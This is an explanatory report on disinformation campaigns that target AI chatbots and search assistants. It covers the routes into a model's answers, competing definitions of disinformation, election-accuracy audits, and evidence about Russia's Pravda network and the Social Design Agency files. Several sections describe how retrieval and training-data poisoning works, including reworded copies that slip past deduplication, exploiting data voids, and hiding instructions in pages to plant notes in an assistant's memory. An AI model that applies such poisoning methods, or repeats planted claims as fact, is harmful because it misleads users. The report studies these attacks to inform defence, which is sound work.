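# Disinformation Campaigns Aimed at AI Assistants and Agents

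## How can a false claim get into an AI system's answers?

Disinformation campaigns aimed at AI systems are attempts by states, political groups or companies to get false or slanted claims into the answers of chatbots and AI search tools. In June 2026, for example, Russia struck a historic monastery in Kyiv, and Kremlin-aligned outlets and accounts blamed Ukraine for the damage. A user who had seen that story could then ask a chatbot why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, put this question to popular chatbots for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, and all of them corrected its false premise.

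An AI assistant's answer is the product of several stages, some of which finished months before the user typed anything. The assistant is built on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. The deployer is the organisation that offers the assistant, and may or may not be the developer that trained the model. It adds a search tool, standing instructions and often a memory, which stores notes about the user. An outsider can try to insert a false claim into the text the model first learns from, the material for later training, the pages a search returns, the assistant's memory, or the user's own question. These routes differ in who can use them and in how long a successful insertion lasts.

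### What the model learned beforehand

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and each correction makes it a little more likely to produce text like that in the collection. It learns grammar and facts this way, along with falsehoods that the text repeats often enough. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three main sources of material: the public internet, partners who grant access to their data, and what users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate.

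An outsider can try to get a false claim into a model's training data by publishing it on a web page, which requires no access to the developer's systems. In a summary of the training data for its model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) describes crawlers that may encounter most forms of public online data, over a collection period from March 2024 to July 2026. The monastery strike falls inside that period, so both the Russian account and the rebuttals were presumably available to collect. Not everything a crawler collects reaches the model, though. For another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* mentions filtering methods that include classification and deduplication (removing repeated copies). Deduplication should weaken the crudest tactic, posting one article on a thousand sites, but it probably does less against a thousand rewordings of that article.

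Governments already supply a lot of this text without aiming at AI. The dataset behind *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) holds 118 million articles, in 114 languages, from news outlets that governments own, operate or heavily influence. In some languages with little text online, such outlets make up a large share of all web data, up to 17.8% for Uyghur. This seems to affect models' answers. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions about China's government and leaders in Chinese and in English. The responses in Chinese were more positive, NPR reports. Other researchers have planted text to see how little it takes to change a model.

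Text learned in pretraining is hard to remove. According to OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI*, the company trains each new generation of models from scratch on a new dataset, so a falsehood from one dataset can persist for as long as people use that generation, unless the developer edits the model. If the page is still online at the next crawl, the next generation may learn the falsehood too. Pretraining is also too slow for an attacker who wants to shape answers about last night's strike, because no model has yet learned from pages about it.

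OpenAI describes later training, or post-training, as the step that makes a model safer and more usable. The developer trains the model to prefer certain kinds of answer, which shapes its tone, how cautious it is, which requests it refuses, and whether it corrects users or goes along with them. Anthropic, for instance, post-trained Sonnet 5.5 towards the values in Claude's constitution, a document that sets out how the company wants the model to behave. For the monastery question, this stage may matter more than any stored fact, because a model with a strong habit of agreeing would accept the premise and start explaining Ukraine's motives.

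Outsiders have a little influence over post-training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. A group with many accounts could in principle feed in slanted conversations, but the effect seems likely to be limited because the developer chooses which material to use and how. Anything the model did learn this way would last until the developer trained it again.

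### Whether the system searches

In June the strike was news, so a good answer had to come from retrieval, which means searching the web when the question is asked and giving the results to the model to read. Products differ greatly in how often they do this. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models with web search available. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Part of the difference comes from the deployer's standing instructions. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the instructions for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478, still more than three times GPT-5.3-chat's count.

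The wording of a question can also affect whether an AI system searches and answers correctly. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial products on 200 questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which was after the models' training data ended, as far as the researchers knew. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on about nine in ten of these questions, while Mistral Small searched on a fifth. The researchers scored each product from −1 to 1, rewarding correct answers that followed a search and penalizing most failures to search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions that contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", but 0.57 to 0.58 on questions without one.

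The question "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" has no time cue. The models in that test were small and released in 2025 or earlier, and Amani and colleagues found that search became more common over time on all four platforms they studied, so search rates have probably risen since. A system that does not search may still answer a question about this week's events in the war using text from last year.

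An outsider has little influence over whether an AI system searches the web. The deployer controls the system's instructions, and the user controls how the question is worded. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that users can also start a search manually. Each decision about whether to search applies to only one question.

### What the search brings back

An assistant that does search rarely sends the question as typed. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT typically rewrites it into one or more targeted queries and may send more specific ones after the first results come in. Google (2026), in a guide for website owners announced in May, describes a similar technique called query fan-out, in which the model generates a set of related searches and runs them at the same time. Amani and colleagues, who also examined 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users, found that the words in these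 queries came mainly from the conversation in the first round and increasingly from earlier search results in later rounds. A planted page could therefore have more influence than a single citation suggests. If it turns up in the first round, it can supply a phrase, such as "Patriot missile", that the assistant searches for in the second.

Ranking then determines which pages the model reads. Google's AI answers draw on its ordinary search index and ranking systems, and a page can appear in them only if Google has indexed it and can show it with a snippet. Google's spam policy forbids mass-producing pages to manipulate its AI responses. However, the first page of results does not reliably show what the model has read. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches from one US location in March and April 2026. In the AI Overviews, the summaries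 that Google places above its results, 29.8% of the cited domains did not appear on the first page for the same query. The cited domains were on average more credible than those on the first page, which suggests that this separate selection does not simply let in unreliable sites.

Only a few pages reach the assistant on each query, from about 5 on DeepSeek to about 14 on ChatGPT in the donated conversations, and the sites they come from differ by platform. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube dominated the results in ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping platform, was prominent only in DeepSeek's results and absent from the rest. A campaign that seeds Reddit threads may therefore influence one assistant's answers but not another's.

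Online pages about the monastery gave conflicting accounts from the first morning. By about eleven o'clock, Russia's Defence Ministry had denied the strike and blamed a misfiring US-made Patriot air-defence missile. The Jerusalem Post reported the statement in *Russia denies hitting historic Kyiv monastery, says US-made missile struck site*. A day later, the Russian state outlet Sputnik published *Ukraine Not Interested in Truth About Kiev-Pechersk Monastery Incident* (2026), which quoted an analyst who accused Ukraine of switching off surveillance cameras to hide the evidence.

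The Security Service of Ukraine, however, reported in *SSU shows wreckage of 'Geran' drone used by russia* that it had found pieces of the fuselage and engine of a Russian Geran-2 attack drone at the site. *The Russian strike on the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra*, by T4P, a coalition that documents war crimes in Ukraine, includes the account of a journalist who saw the second impact and filmed the wreckage. The Ukrainian fact-checking site StopFake debunked the Patriot story. An assistant that retrieved only the Sputnik page would have had little reason to correct the user. This is more likely to happen when reliable pages are scarce, a condition known as a data void.

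Influence gained quickly through search can also be lost quickly, because a search company can immediately drop a page from its index or stop answering the query. After NPR showed Microsoft the searches on which Bing's summaries had failed, those searches no longer produced a summary. Google said it had already updated some of its responses. But removing one page leaves copies of the story on other sites. Reliable publishers can also withdraw their pages. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* describes the test of a setting that lets a site keep its pages out of AI answers. If reputable outlets use it more than propagandists do, the remaining pages will be less reliable on average.

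### How the answer takes shape

The model writes its answer from the pages it has read and what it learned in training, and attaches citations. The amount of work involved varies by product. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for software developers, contrasts a quick mode, in which the model passes along a response based on the top results, with an "agentic" mode, in which a reasoning model manages the search. One well-placed false page would presumably do more damage in the quick mode, because no step prompts the model to check it.

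Readers can only partly check an answer through its citations. Amani and colleagues broke answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok into single claims and found that between 14% and 53% of the claims rested on pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite. At least another 15% to 20% traced to no retrieved page. A false claim can therefore come from a page that the reader never sees listed. Xu and colleagues broke Google's overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. Of all the claims, 4.1% conflicted with the source and 7.0% did not appear in the source text that the researchers could retrieve. Overviews that cited better sources were not much more faithful to them. These errors make it harder to trace a planted claim back to its page, although outsiders do not cause them and they last only as long as the answer does.

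### Memory and the user's own question

Many assistants keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT may draw on saved memories when it rewrites a search query. In OpenAI's example, someone who has mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, and the search becomes "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". A political belief could affect searches in the same way. If the notes record an interest in "Ukraine's attack on the monastery", later searches may start from that phrase. To exploit this, an outsider would have to persuade the user first or hide an instruction in a page that the assistant reads. The note would then remain until somebody deleted it, and it would affect only that user.

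The last way a false claim can get in is through the user's question. Someone who asks "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" assumes the false claim is true and asks only for a motive. NPR and NewsGuard tested this by writing two questions for each of 15 false stories, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true. A false premise can do harm during the search, by putting the campaign's own vocabulary into the queries, and during the answer, by encouraging the model to confirm the story in order to be helpful. The effect normally ends with the conversation, but it takes the campaign no extra effort, because posts written to persuade people already lead them to ask such questions.

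### AI as target and AI as tool

Propagandists also use AI to make material intended for people. NPR reports that at least one pro-Kremlin site has published more articles since its operators started using generative AI. In the monastery case, Euronews examined AI images that accompanied posts claiming photographers had waited on rooftops to capture the strike (*AI images falsely claim Kyiv monastery strike was staged*, 2026).

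*AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) describes campaigns that target AI systems by manipulating the sources those systems read. Carl Miller, who led research on the subject at the British think tank Demos, distinguishes attacks on training data from RAG poisoning (also known as retrieval poisoning), which manipulates content on the live web without changing the model. The same operation can use AI to produce disinformation and also target AI, as when one AI system writes articles for another to find. The discussion here concerns AI as a target, a distinction that matters because labeling AI-made images does not stop a chatbot from citing a false article that a person wrote.

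### Why politics, war and elections are easy targets

Political facts are often newer than the model's training data. For an event like the monastery strike, the assistant depends on whatever pages exist that morning, and a government press office can publish before investigators have examined the wreckage. Elections have the same problem, because allegations about a candidate can appear in the last week and be corrected only after people have voted.

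Two of the main official accounts of the strike also came from interested parties, the governments fighting the war. A rule that excluded such sources would have discarded the Ukrainian drone evidence along with the Russian denial. Eyewitnesses and debris filmed by other people corroborated the Ukrainian account but not the Russian one. Weighing that corroboration takes more than a list of trusted websites. One response is to answer less often. Xu and colleagues found that Google showed an AI Overview for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions, but markedly less often on politically sensitive topics.

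Some disputes are about which facts to stress. The question of who hit the monastery has a true answer, whatever the two governments say, but there can be two accurate descriptions of who holds a given town in eastern Ukraine. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* points out that Russian media stress which army controls the ground, while Ukrainian media stress the internationally recognised border. An assistant that adopts only one of these descriptions has taken a side, even though a fact-checker would find no error in its answer.

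## What separates disinformation from misinformation?

In June 2026, researchers asked six chatbots how Arizona voters could fix a mail ballot whose signature the election office could not verify. Five of the six said voters had five business days after Election Day. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) points out that the limit for 2026 was five calendar days and that the longer one came from an earlier version of the law. A voter who relied on the chatbots' answer could have been two days late, although nobody had set out to deceive voters.

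By comparison, a fraudulent article from the 2017 French presidential election claimed that Saudi Arabia was funding Emmanuel Macron. A website made to look like a newspaper might carry the article, and a reader who believes it might repost it. The chatbot, the website and the reader would all have passed on something false, but definitions of disinformation classify them differently.

### Harm, intention and function

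Misinformation is false information that people share without meaning harm, and disinformation is false information that they knowingly share to cause harm. Genuine information shared to cause harm is called malinformation. These are the best-known definitions, and they come from a 2017 report by Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan. The Council of Europe and the American and Canadian cybersecurity agencies use them.

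El Mawas (2025), in *Information Hazards as Activity and Content*, objects to the word "harm", which Wardle and Derakhshan never define. Whoever invented the Saudi story may have wanted to help Macron's rival, Marine Le Pen, or to protect France from a president they thought unfit. On a strict reading of Wardle and Derakhshan's definition, a well-meaning liar would not be spreading disinformation. Many researchers therefore define disinformation by an intention to mislead instead of an intention to harm. In this report, misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intention of those who spread it, and disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to mislead.

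Even that may be too narrow. *What Is Disinformation?* (Fallis, 2015) defines disinformation as misleading information that has the function of misleading someone. Information can acquire this function because its source intends it to mislead, or because its source systematically benefits when it does. For example, some website owners sincerely believe the conspiracy theories they promote, but the false stories attract the readers who keep the site going, so it is no accident that the site misleads people. The *Chicago Tribune*'s headline "Dewey Defeats Truman" was an honest mistake, with neither an intent to mislead nor a systematic benefit behind it.

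Harris (2023), in *Beyond Belief*, doubts the conspiracy example. Conspiracy theories may strike us as disinformation because people often use them to manipulate others, and without that intention they may be mere misinformation. Harris keeps intention in the definition, but the intention is to manipulate behaviour. A source can do this by creating false beliefs or by keeping people from forming true ones. After Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down over Ukraine in 2014, Kremlin outlets offered several incompatible stories, including an attack by Ukrainian jets on American instructions and a NATO attempt on Vladimir Putin's plane. Nobody could believe them all, and the apparent aim was to confuse viewers. The stories about the Kyiv monastery were somewhat similar, since a misfired Patriot is an accident while photographers waiting on rooftops imply a plan. A chatbot that answered "accounts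 differ" would repeat no false claim but could still help such a campaign by leaving users unsure what happened.

Simion (2023), in *Knowledge and Disinformation*, defines disinformation without reference to intention or function, as any content that tends to create or increase ignorance in normal conditions. A message *r* carries disinformation about a true proposition *p* if it makes *p* less probable on the audience's evidence (P(*p* | *r*) < P(*p*)). Simion imagines an AI system that learns by itself to spread false claims about Covid vaccines, though its designer never intended this and nobody benefits. Simion counts this as disinformation, but Harris thinks the answer should depend on what the system's creators intended.

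Simion's definition is also very broad. Suppose Mary dislikes rain but is out for a walk in it. The true remark that it is raining makes it less probable that she is out, so the remark counts as disinformation. Simion accepts this result and argues that calling the remark disinformation only sounds wrong because nobody was discussing Mary's walk. That reply may save the definition, but almost every wrong answer from a chatbot would then be disinformation. Such a broad definition is useful for measuring the damage to users, but much less useful for determining whether a campaign is under way. Rambod, Samadi and Eslami (2026) propose a hybrid of Fallis's and Simion's accounts.

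### True statements that mislead

A statement can mislead without being false. Fallis gives the example of Saint Athanasius, whose pursuers did not recognise him and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He truthfully replied, "Not far away." Fallis also cites a television commercial that showed one roach killer beating another, but used roaches bred to resist the rival's poison. Political spin misleads by stressing only certain facts. Fallis counts all of these as disinformation, and so does *A Unified Account of Information, Misinformation, and Disinformation*, which defines disinformation by intention and misleadingness instead of truth.

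Selective reporting is harder to classify when the reporter is sincere. Simion describes a trusted local journalist who is too impressed by any scientific disagreement and accurately reports that some scientists dispute climate change. Viewers come away thinking that the question is open. Simion regards this as a classic case of disinformation, but if disinformation requires an intention to mislead, the report is misinformation, even though what it says is true.

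Harris argues that a nativist politician who keeps repeating accurate figures on crimes by immigrants may be spreading disinformation even if no listener ends up with a false belief, because the repetition strengthens an association between immigrants and crime. This test seems too broad for chatbot answers, since a lot of ordinary campaign advertising also tries to build associations. A more workable rule is to count a true statement as disinformation when it is likely to create a false belief and somebody selected it for that purpose. By this rule, a description of the front line in eastern Ukraine is not disinformation merely because it leaves out the recognised border.

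### The three cases compared

Applied to the Arizona deadline, the fake newspaper and the sincere reader, the definitions give these results:

| Definition | Chatbot's outdated deadline | Fake newspaper | Reader who believes and reposts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wardle and Derakhshan: false and knowingly shared to cause harm | Misinformation | Disinformation, if the operator meant harm | Misinformation |
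| Fallis: has the function of misleading | Honest error | Disinformation, even if the operator believes the story but profits from misleading people | Disinformation, because of the source behind it |
| Harris: somebody intends it to manipulate behaviour | Misinformation | Disinformation | Disinformation, spread by a true believer |
| Simion: tends to create ignorance | Disinformation | Disinformation | Disinformation |
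| El Mawas: intention belongs to the act, not the text | False content with no intention to mislead | An act of disinformation | An act of misinformation with the same content |

The definitions disagree most about people who believe a falsehood and pass it on. Fallis compares them to a press secretary who innocently repeats the boss's lie, which remains disinformation because the boss means to mislead. El Mawas avoids the problem by separating content from activity, since intentions belong to people rather than texts. When a grandfather shares a deliberately misleading TikTok video about vaccine side effects, he is engaging in misinformation, even though whoever made the video was engaging in disinformation.

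A chatbot that repeats the Saudi story is roughly in the grandfather's position. It has passed on a campaign's claim without its developer or deployer intending to mislead anyone. But the intent of the people who planted the claim still matters in practice, because it affects what other evidence the chatbot will find.

### What intention changes for a machine

People who make honest mistakes independently tend to make different ones. If several reporters misremember a date, they will probably give different wrong dates, and the most common answer may still be right. Some machine errors are also easy to catch by comparing sources. In a 2024 test described in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Meta's Llama 2 generated the claim that Californians could vote by text message, which almost any second source would have contradicted.

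The false statements in a disinformation campaign agree with each other because the same people wrote or commissioned them. Comparing sources normally helps catch errors, but here it makes the false claim look stronger.

A small calculation shows by how much. Suppose that a claim starts with a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a report of the claim is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each independent report then triples the odds, so that after *n* of them the odds are

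(1/9) × 3ⁿ.

One report raises the probability to 25%, two to 50%, three to 75% and four to 90%. After five, the odds are 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

Now suppose that the five reports are copies of one. The copies would have appeared whether or not the original was right, so they add no evidence, and the probability stays at 25%. A system that counts pages treats this case like the first and assigns near certainty to a claim that is probably false. It should count independent sources instead, so five pages that go back to two independent reporters justify a probability of 50%.

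Even 25% is too high for a planted story. If the campaign would have published the story whether or not it was true, its report is equally likely either way, so the odds don't change and the claim should stay at 10%. A system has to recognise that the copies share an origin, which is difficult because a campaign can reword each one so that the pages look independent.

A campaign can also choose where and when to place its claims. It can pick a subject with few reliable pages, or the hours before investigators have reached the site of a strike, whereas honest errors turn up wherever people are careless or out of date. It can also adapt when defences improve. *Fake News and Misinformation* describes an arms race between online platforms, creators of misleading content and its consumers, in which the kinds of content that succeed keep changing. A system that does well on last month's planted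 stories may therefore do worse on next month's. This is much less of a worry with honest errors, because an old page about Arizona's ballot rules will not change when a developer filters it out.

### Wrong answers with no campaign behind them

Audits of voting information in 2026 show errors that arise without an adversary. The Arizona deadline comes from one of the most detailed audits, published in September by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and authoritarianism. For each of ten states, de la Fuente and colleagues wrote 15 ordinary questions about topics such as registration and mail voting, and five leading questions built on false or misleading claims. They asked six models each question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search available, and collected 2,400 responses. For the ordinary questions, they first compiled full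 answers from official sources. A language model flagged possible errors, and seven analysts then coded the responses by hand.

In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. In Spanish, 55% of answers overall were accurate and complete, a lower share than in English mainly because answers left out details that a voter would need. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports that every major commercial model also did much worse in Spanish in a separate audit of voting questions.

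Some of these errors varied from model to model. Accuracy ranged from 30% to 83% on questions about Ohio and from 27% to 87% on North Carolina, so a second chatbot might well have exposed a mistake by the first. On Arizona, the models did similarly badly, with only 23 percentage points between the best and worst. On Pennsylvania, every model wrongly answered in at least one language that a missing or incorrect date on the envelope could by itself invalidate a mail ballot, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025.

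Many AI systems can make the same honest error when they rely on the same outdated information, so matching wrong answers do not prove a disinformation campaign. The remedies differ, however, because an election office can correct an outdated rule by updating its website, while the operator of a fake newspaper does not want to correct anything.

The researchers found no evidence of successful training-data manipulation. They based this on the citations, which showed no tendency to favour partisan sources. On ordinary questions, 60% of citations went to government sources. This is fairly weak evidence, because citations mostly show what a search returned, and a model need not cite what it learned in training. The errors are more persuasive evidence, because old laws and dates from past elections explain many of them, and it is hard to see who would have gained from planting them.

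The models handled the leading questions much better. They refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of English responses and 89% of Spanish ones, and affirmed it in only 1% and 2%. They coped better with familiar false stories about elections than with routine facts, which the researchers attribute to the heavy press coverage and fact-checking of past fraud claims. The models did worse when claims were less concrete. Five of the six failed to refute the claim in a question about ballot harvesting, the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina. Muse Spark gave ambiguous answers to 22% of the English leading questions and Gemini to 18%, which could help a campaign that only aims to create doubt.

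These numbers are not a direct measure of what voters see. ISD chose states with changing or disputed rules, so the share of flawed answers is probably higher than the national share. The researchers also reached five of the models through developer interfaces, which may lack the consumer products' safeguards. But they asked single questions about well-known controversies, and they describe their findings as an encouraging best case.

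Other audits found very different error rates, partly because they counted different things. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports factual errors in 6.9% of answers from Google AI and 8.2% from ChatGPT in autumn 2025, and in none of the 402 responses it collected early in 2026. But it did not count omissions as errors, and ChatGPT left out candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. At least 79 of the 402 responses were lists of links from Google, with no prose that could contain errors. The company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Given these background error rates, a false answer about an election is very little evidence that somebody planted it.

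### Where the distinction breaks down

Fallis compares disinformation to a Van Gogh. A perfect copy of *The Starry Night* would not be a Van Gogh, because he did not paint it, and two identical sentences can likewise differ in where they came from and why. A model that reads only the sentence cannot detect the difference. In *Conceptualizing Disinformation*, Hayward (2021) notes that fact-checkers can in principle identify and correct misinformation through fairly straightforward research. To establish an intention to mislead, investigators have to find out who runs a site, who pays for it, who benefits, and whether the same text appeared elsewhere at the same time. An assistant with a search tool can look up some of this, but it usually relies on what investigators have already found.

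The same sentence can also change category as it spreads. "Arizona voters have five business days" once accurately described the law for federal elections, but it was misinformation in a chatbot's answer in June 2026. If a political operative had then texted that answer to an opponent's supporters so that they would miss the deadline, it would have become disinformation, and a recipient who forwarded it in good faith would have been spreading misinformation again. Fallis adds that information can become disinformation when its source sees that people are being misled and could correct them but does not, because the result is then no longer an accident. By that standard, a company that knows about the wrong deadline and leaves it in place is more at fault than one that has not noticed. State-coordinated media complicate the distinction further because they can influence a model even when nobody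 aimed them at one.

Finally, people use the label itself as a political weapon. The researcher Caroline Jack, quoted in Commons Library's *Disinformation vs Misinformation*, observes that because intent is hard to prove, people more often say "misinformation", and deceptive actors can exploit this milder word to protect their credibility. An official can also abuse the stronger word by calling an awkward but accurate report disinformation before anyone has checked it, which is one reason people dispute who may apply the label. A campaign could also publish fifty pages that call a true report a hoax. If the pages all repeat one press release, they provide no more evidence than the press release does, but a system that judges claims by counting pages will reject the true report, just as it would accept a false one that enough pages repeated.

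## Who is trying to influence AI systems, and what is the evidence?

At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, John Mark Dougan, a former American deputy sheriff with asylum in Russia, said pro-Russian stories should come from many different sources because the variety would affect future AI. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media quoted Dougan as saying "we can actually change worldwide AI". Operators seldom state their aims this openly, so investigators usually have to infer from other evidence whether a campaign targets AI systems.

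Statements of intent are speeches, contracts or internal plans that name AI systems as a target. They are the best evidence of what somebody wants, but they cannot show that anyone carried out the plan or that it worked. They also often come from people with something to sell. The research newsletter gnidaproject wrote in *New John Mark Dougan's fake media network* that Dougan's speech sounded almost like business talk.

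A website owner's behaviour is good evidence that a page is meant for machines when it would make little sense otherwise, as with adding a file that crawlers read but visitors never see. Such evidence can identify the intended audience even if the owner denies it, but it cannot show whether the page is false. Many apparent examples are ambiguous because website owners were tailoring pages to search engines' crawlers long before chatbots existed.

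If a network publishes far more than its few human readers could want, that is poor evidence that it is writing for AI systems, because software can copy and translate articles at almost no cost. The volume does show that there is a lot of material for AI systems to collect.

### The Pravda network

The evidence against the Pravda network, the best-known suspect, is mainly the volume of its output. VIGINUM, the French government's agency against foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024. Its report, *Portal Kombat*, described 193 connected websites that looked like news portals. The oldest group dated from 2013 and mostly carried inoffensive local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the operators added 41 sites for Ukrainian towns, and these were more aggressive. In 2023 they launched five sites aimed at Western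 countries that supported Ukraine. The addresses of these sites contained "pravda", the Russian word for truth.

These sites published only copied material. Software took posts from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and apparently machine-translated them. One French article rendered the name of Catherine Colonna, who had recently been foreign minister, as "The Column". The five sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months of 2023, but averaged only about 31,000 visits each in November.

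VIGINUM explained all this in terms of human readers who arrived through search engines, and did not suggest that the sites were aimed at AI. The French site did not rank highly for general searches such as "Russia War", but it came top of Google's results for narrow searches tied to current events, such as "leader palestine syndicate".

The network expanded in the European Union within weeks of its exposure, according to EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024). A year later, DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) confirmed a link between the network and TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea whose logo appeared on archived pages of the earliest sites. DFRLab is the digital forensics unit of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

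The claim that the network was aimed at language models dates from 26 February 2025, when the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, published *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops*. The report counted 97 distinct Pravda sites, including ones devoted to NATO, Emmanuel Macron and the Basque language. Ten randomly chosen sites published an average of 213 articles each in 48 hours, which the researchers scaled up to more than 3.6 million articles a year for the whole network.

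That figure is rough. The Serbian-language site supplied 1,112 of the sample's 2,134 articles, and without it the same method gives about 2 million a year. But the sample missed the site for the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, so the researchers thought their estimate was too low. DFRLab and the Finnish company Check First have since counted more than 3.7 million articles.

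Hardly anyone read the sites. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, and the average visit lasted 29 seconds. Of the 67 Telegram channels that the sites linked to, half had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites had no search function, and scrolling sometimes failed. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the sites were most likely meant for search engines' crawlers and the programs that gather text for language models. It named the practice of targeting those text-gathering programs "LLM grooming".

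The group wrote only that the network "may" have been built to flood language models, and it offered two other explanations. The operators might want to saturate the web so that people, news sites and encyclopedias pick up their material. They might also want people to see the same claim in several places, because repetition makes a claim more believable. All three motives could be present at once. Some later accounts were less cautious. For example, the subtitle of *Exposing Pravda* (Châtelet, 2025) presented the poisoning of AI models as an established fact.

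### Why its purpose is disputed

The strongest argument for grooming is that the network is large but shows no sign of trying to attract human readers. The American Sunlight Project points out that Russian operators have spent substantial sums on reaching people elsewhere. The group also notes that the Pravda sites appeared in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT.

The timing is weaker evidence than it seems. VIGINUM found nearly the same design on sites the operators had created from April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and the Pravda sites look like an extension of that work to new countries. Russia was also imitating reference works by then. DFRLab's *Pro-Kremlin Wikipedia alternative off to a rough start* (2022) describes Runiversalis, a propaganda site built on Wikipedia's software. The broken pages may still have been meant for people to read. VIGINUM found videos with Russian titles on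 the network's French and German social media accounts, and attributed such mistakes to careless automation.

A site with few visitors can still reach people through other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. The links fit both the saturation and grooming theories, because people and language models both learn from Wikipedia. However, about four-fifths of the links were on Russian and Ukrainian pages, and most pointed to one of the older sites, crimea-news. The count also does not show who added the links, and some editors may just have wanted a source for a local event.

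Evidence that the Pravda network's material reaches AI systems does not show that the network intends to influence them, because crawlers collect a great deal of text that nobody wrote for them. DFRLab has found Pravda pages in an archive that developers use for training, and NewsGuard's Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, found chatbots repeating claims that the network spread. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* quotes a 2025 study in the *Misinformation Review*, a Harvard journal, that found "little evidence to support the grooming theory". That study audited chatbots' answers, and weak effects on those answers would not disprove an intention to groom chatbots, since a campaign can make a serious attempt and fail.

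A simpler explanation, favoured by sceptics, is that the network exists largely for show. Maxim Alyukov, writing for Al Jazeera in *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, notes that its small audience has long puzzled researchers. The Pravda operators opened a Basque site and filled it with material unrelated to the Basques, which makes sense if a contractor is paid by the number of articles or countries covered. Whoever pays the contractor can then report a presence on several continents without asking who reads the sites. The show may also be meant for Western observers, since alarming reports about a Russian operation corrupting AI make Russia look more powerful.

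We would expect high output and low readership under any of these theories, so counting more articles and readers will not decide between them, but an internal order or a contract might. Dougan's remark is much weaker evidence, because he is known for a separate network of fake news sites and was speaking generally about what "we" could do. The purpose may also have changed. Operators who first targeted search engines could have learned from the coverage in 2025 that their articles might influence chatbots, and continued for that reason.

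### The Social Design Agency files

Another Russian operator, the Social Design Agency, has a written plan that mentions AI. The Moscow firm is under American, British and EU sanctions for its influence campaigns. Delfi Estonia obtained some of its files and shared them with others, including the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026) published their account, *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*, on 27 May. In the leaked chats, a user identified in a leaked spreadsheet as Sofia Zakharova, a senior official in Russia's presidential administration, appears to oversee funding.

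Bloomberg followed on 24 June with *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a report on 73 files dating from May 2023 to April 2026. According to the report, the files suggest that Russian operators are moving beyond social media posts and trying to control the sources that search engines and chatbots draw on. Most of the files carry no company logo, but European officials and researchers judged them genuine. Bloomberg also used old internet address records, which would be difficult to fake, to confirm that 42 websites in the leaked screenshots had existed, almost all of them on one Russian server address that also appears in the files.

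*Projects 2026*, an English translation of the most relevant file, lists eight projects for 2026. Only two name AI platforms as a target, and both involve a "self-populating knowledge base", an imitation of Wikipedia with pro-Russian changes. (Another project, "AI News", would produce videos for people in France.) For the German version of the knowledge base, the file reports working servers and a database of over 200,000 pages. The monthly targets are to edit 100 articles, promote edited articles in search engines 200 times, and "train" six AI platforms on them 500 times.

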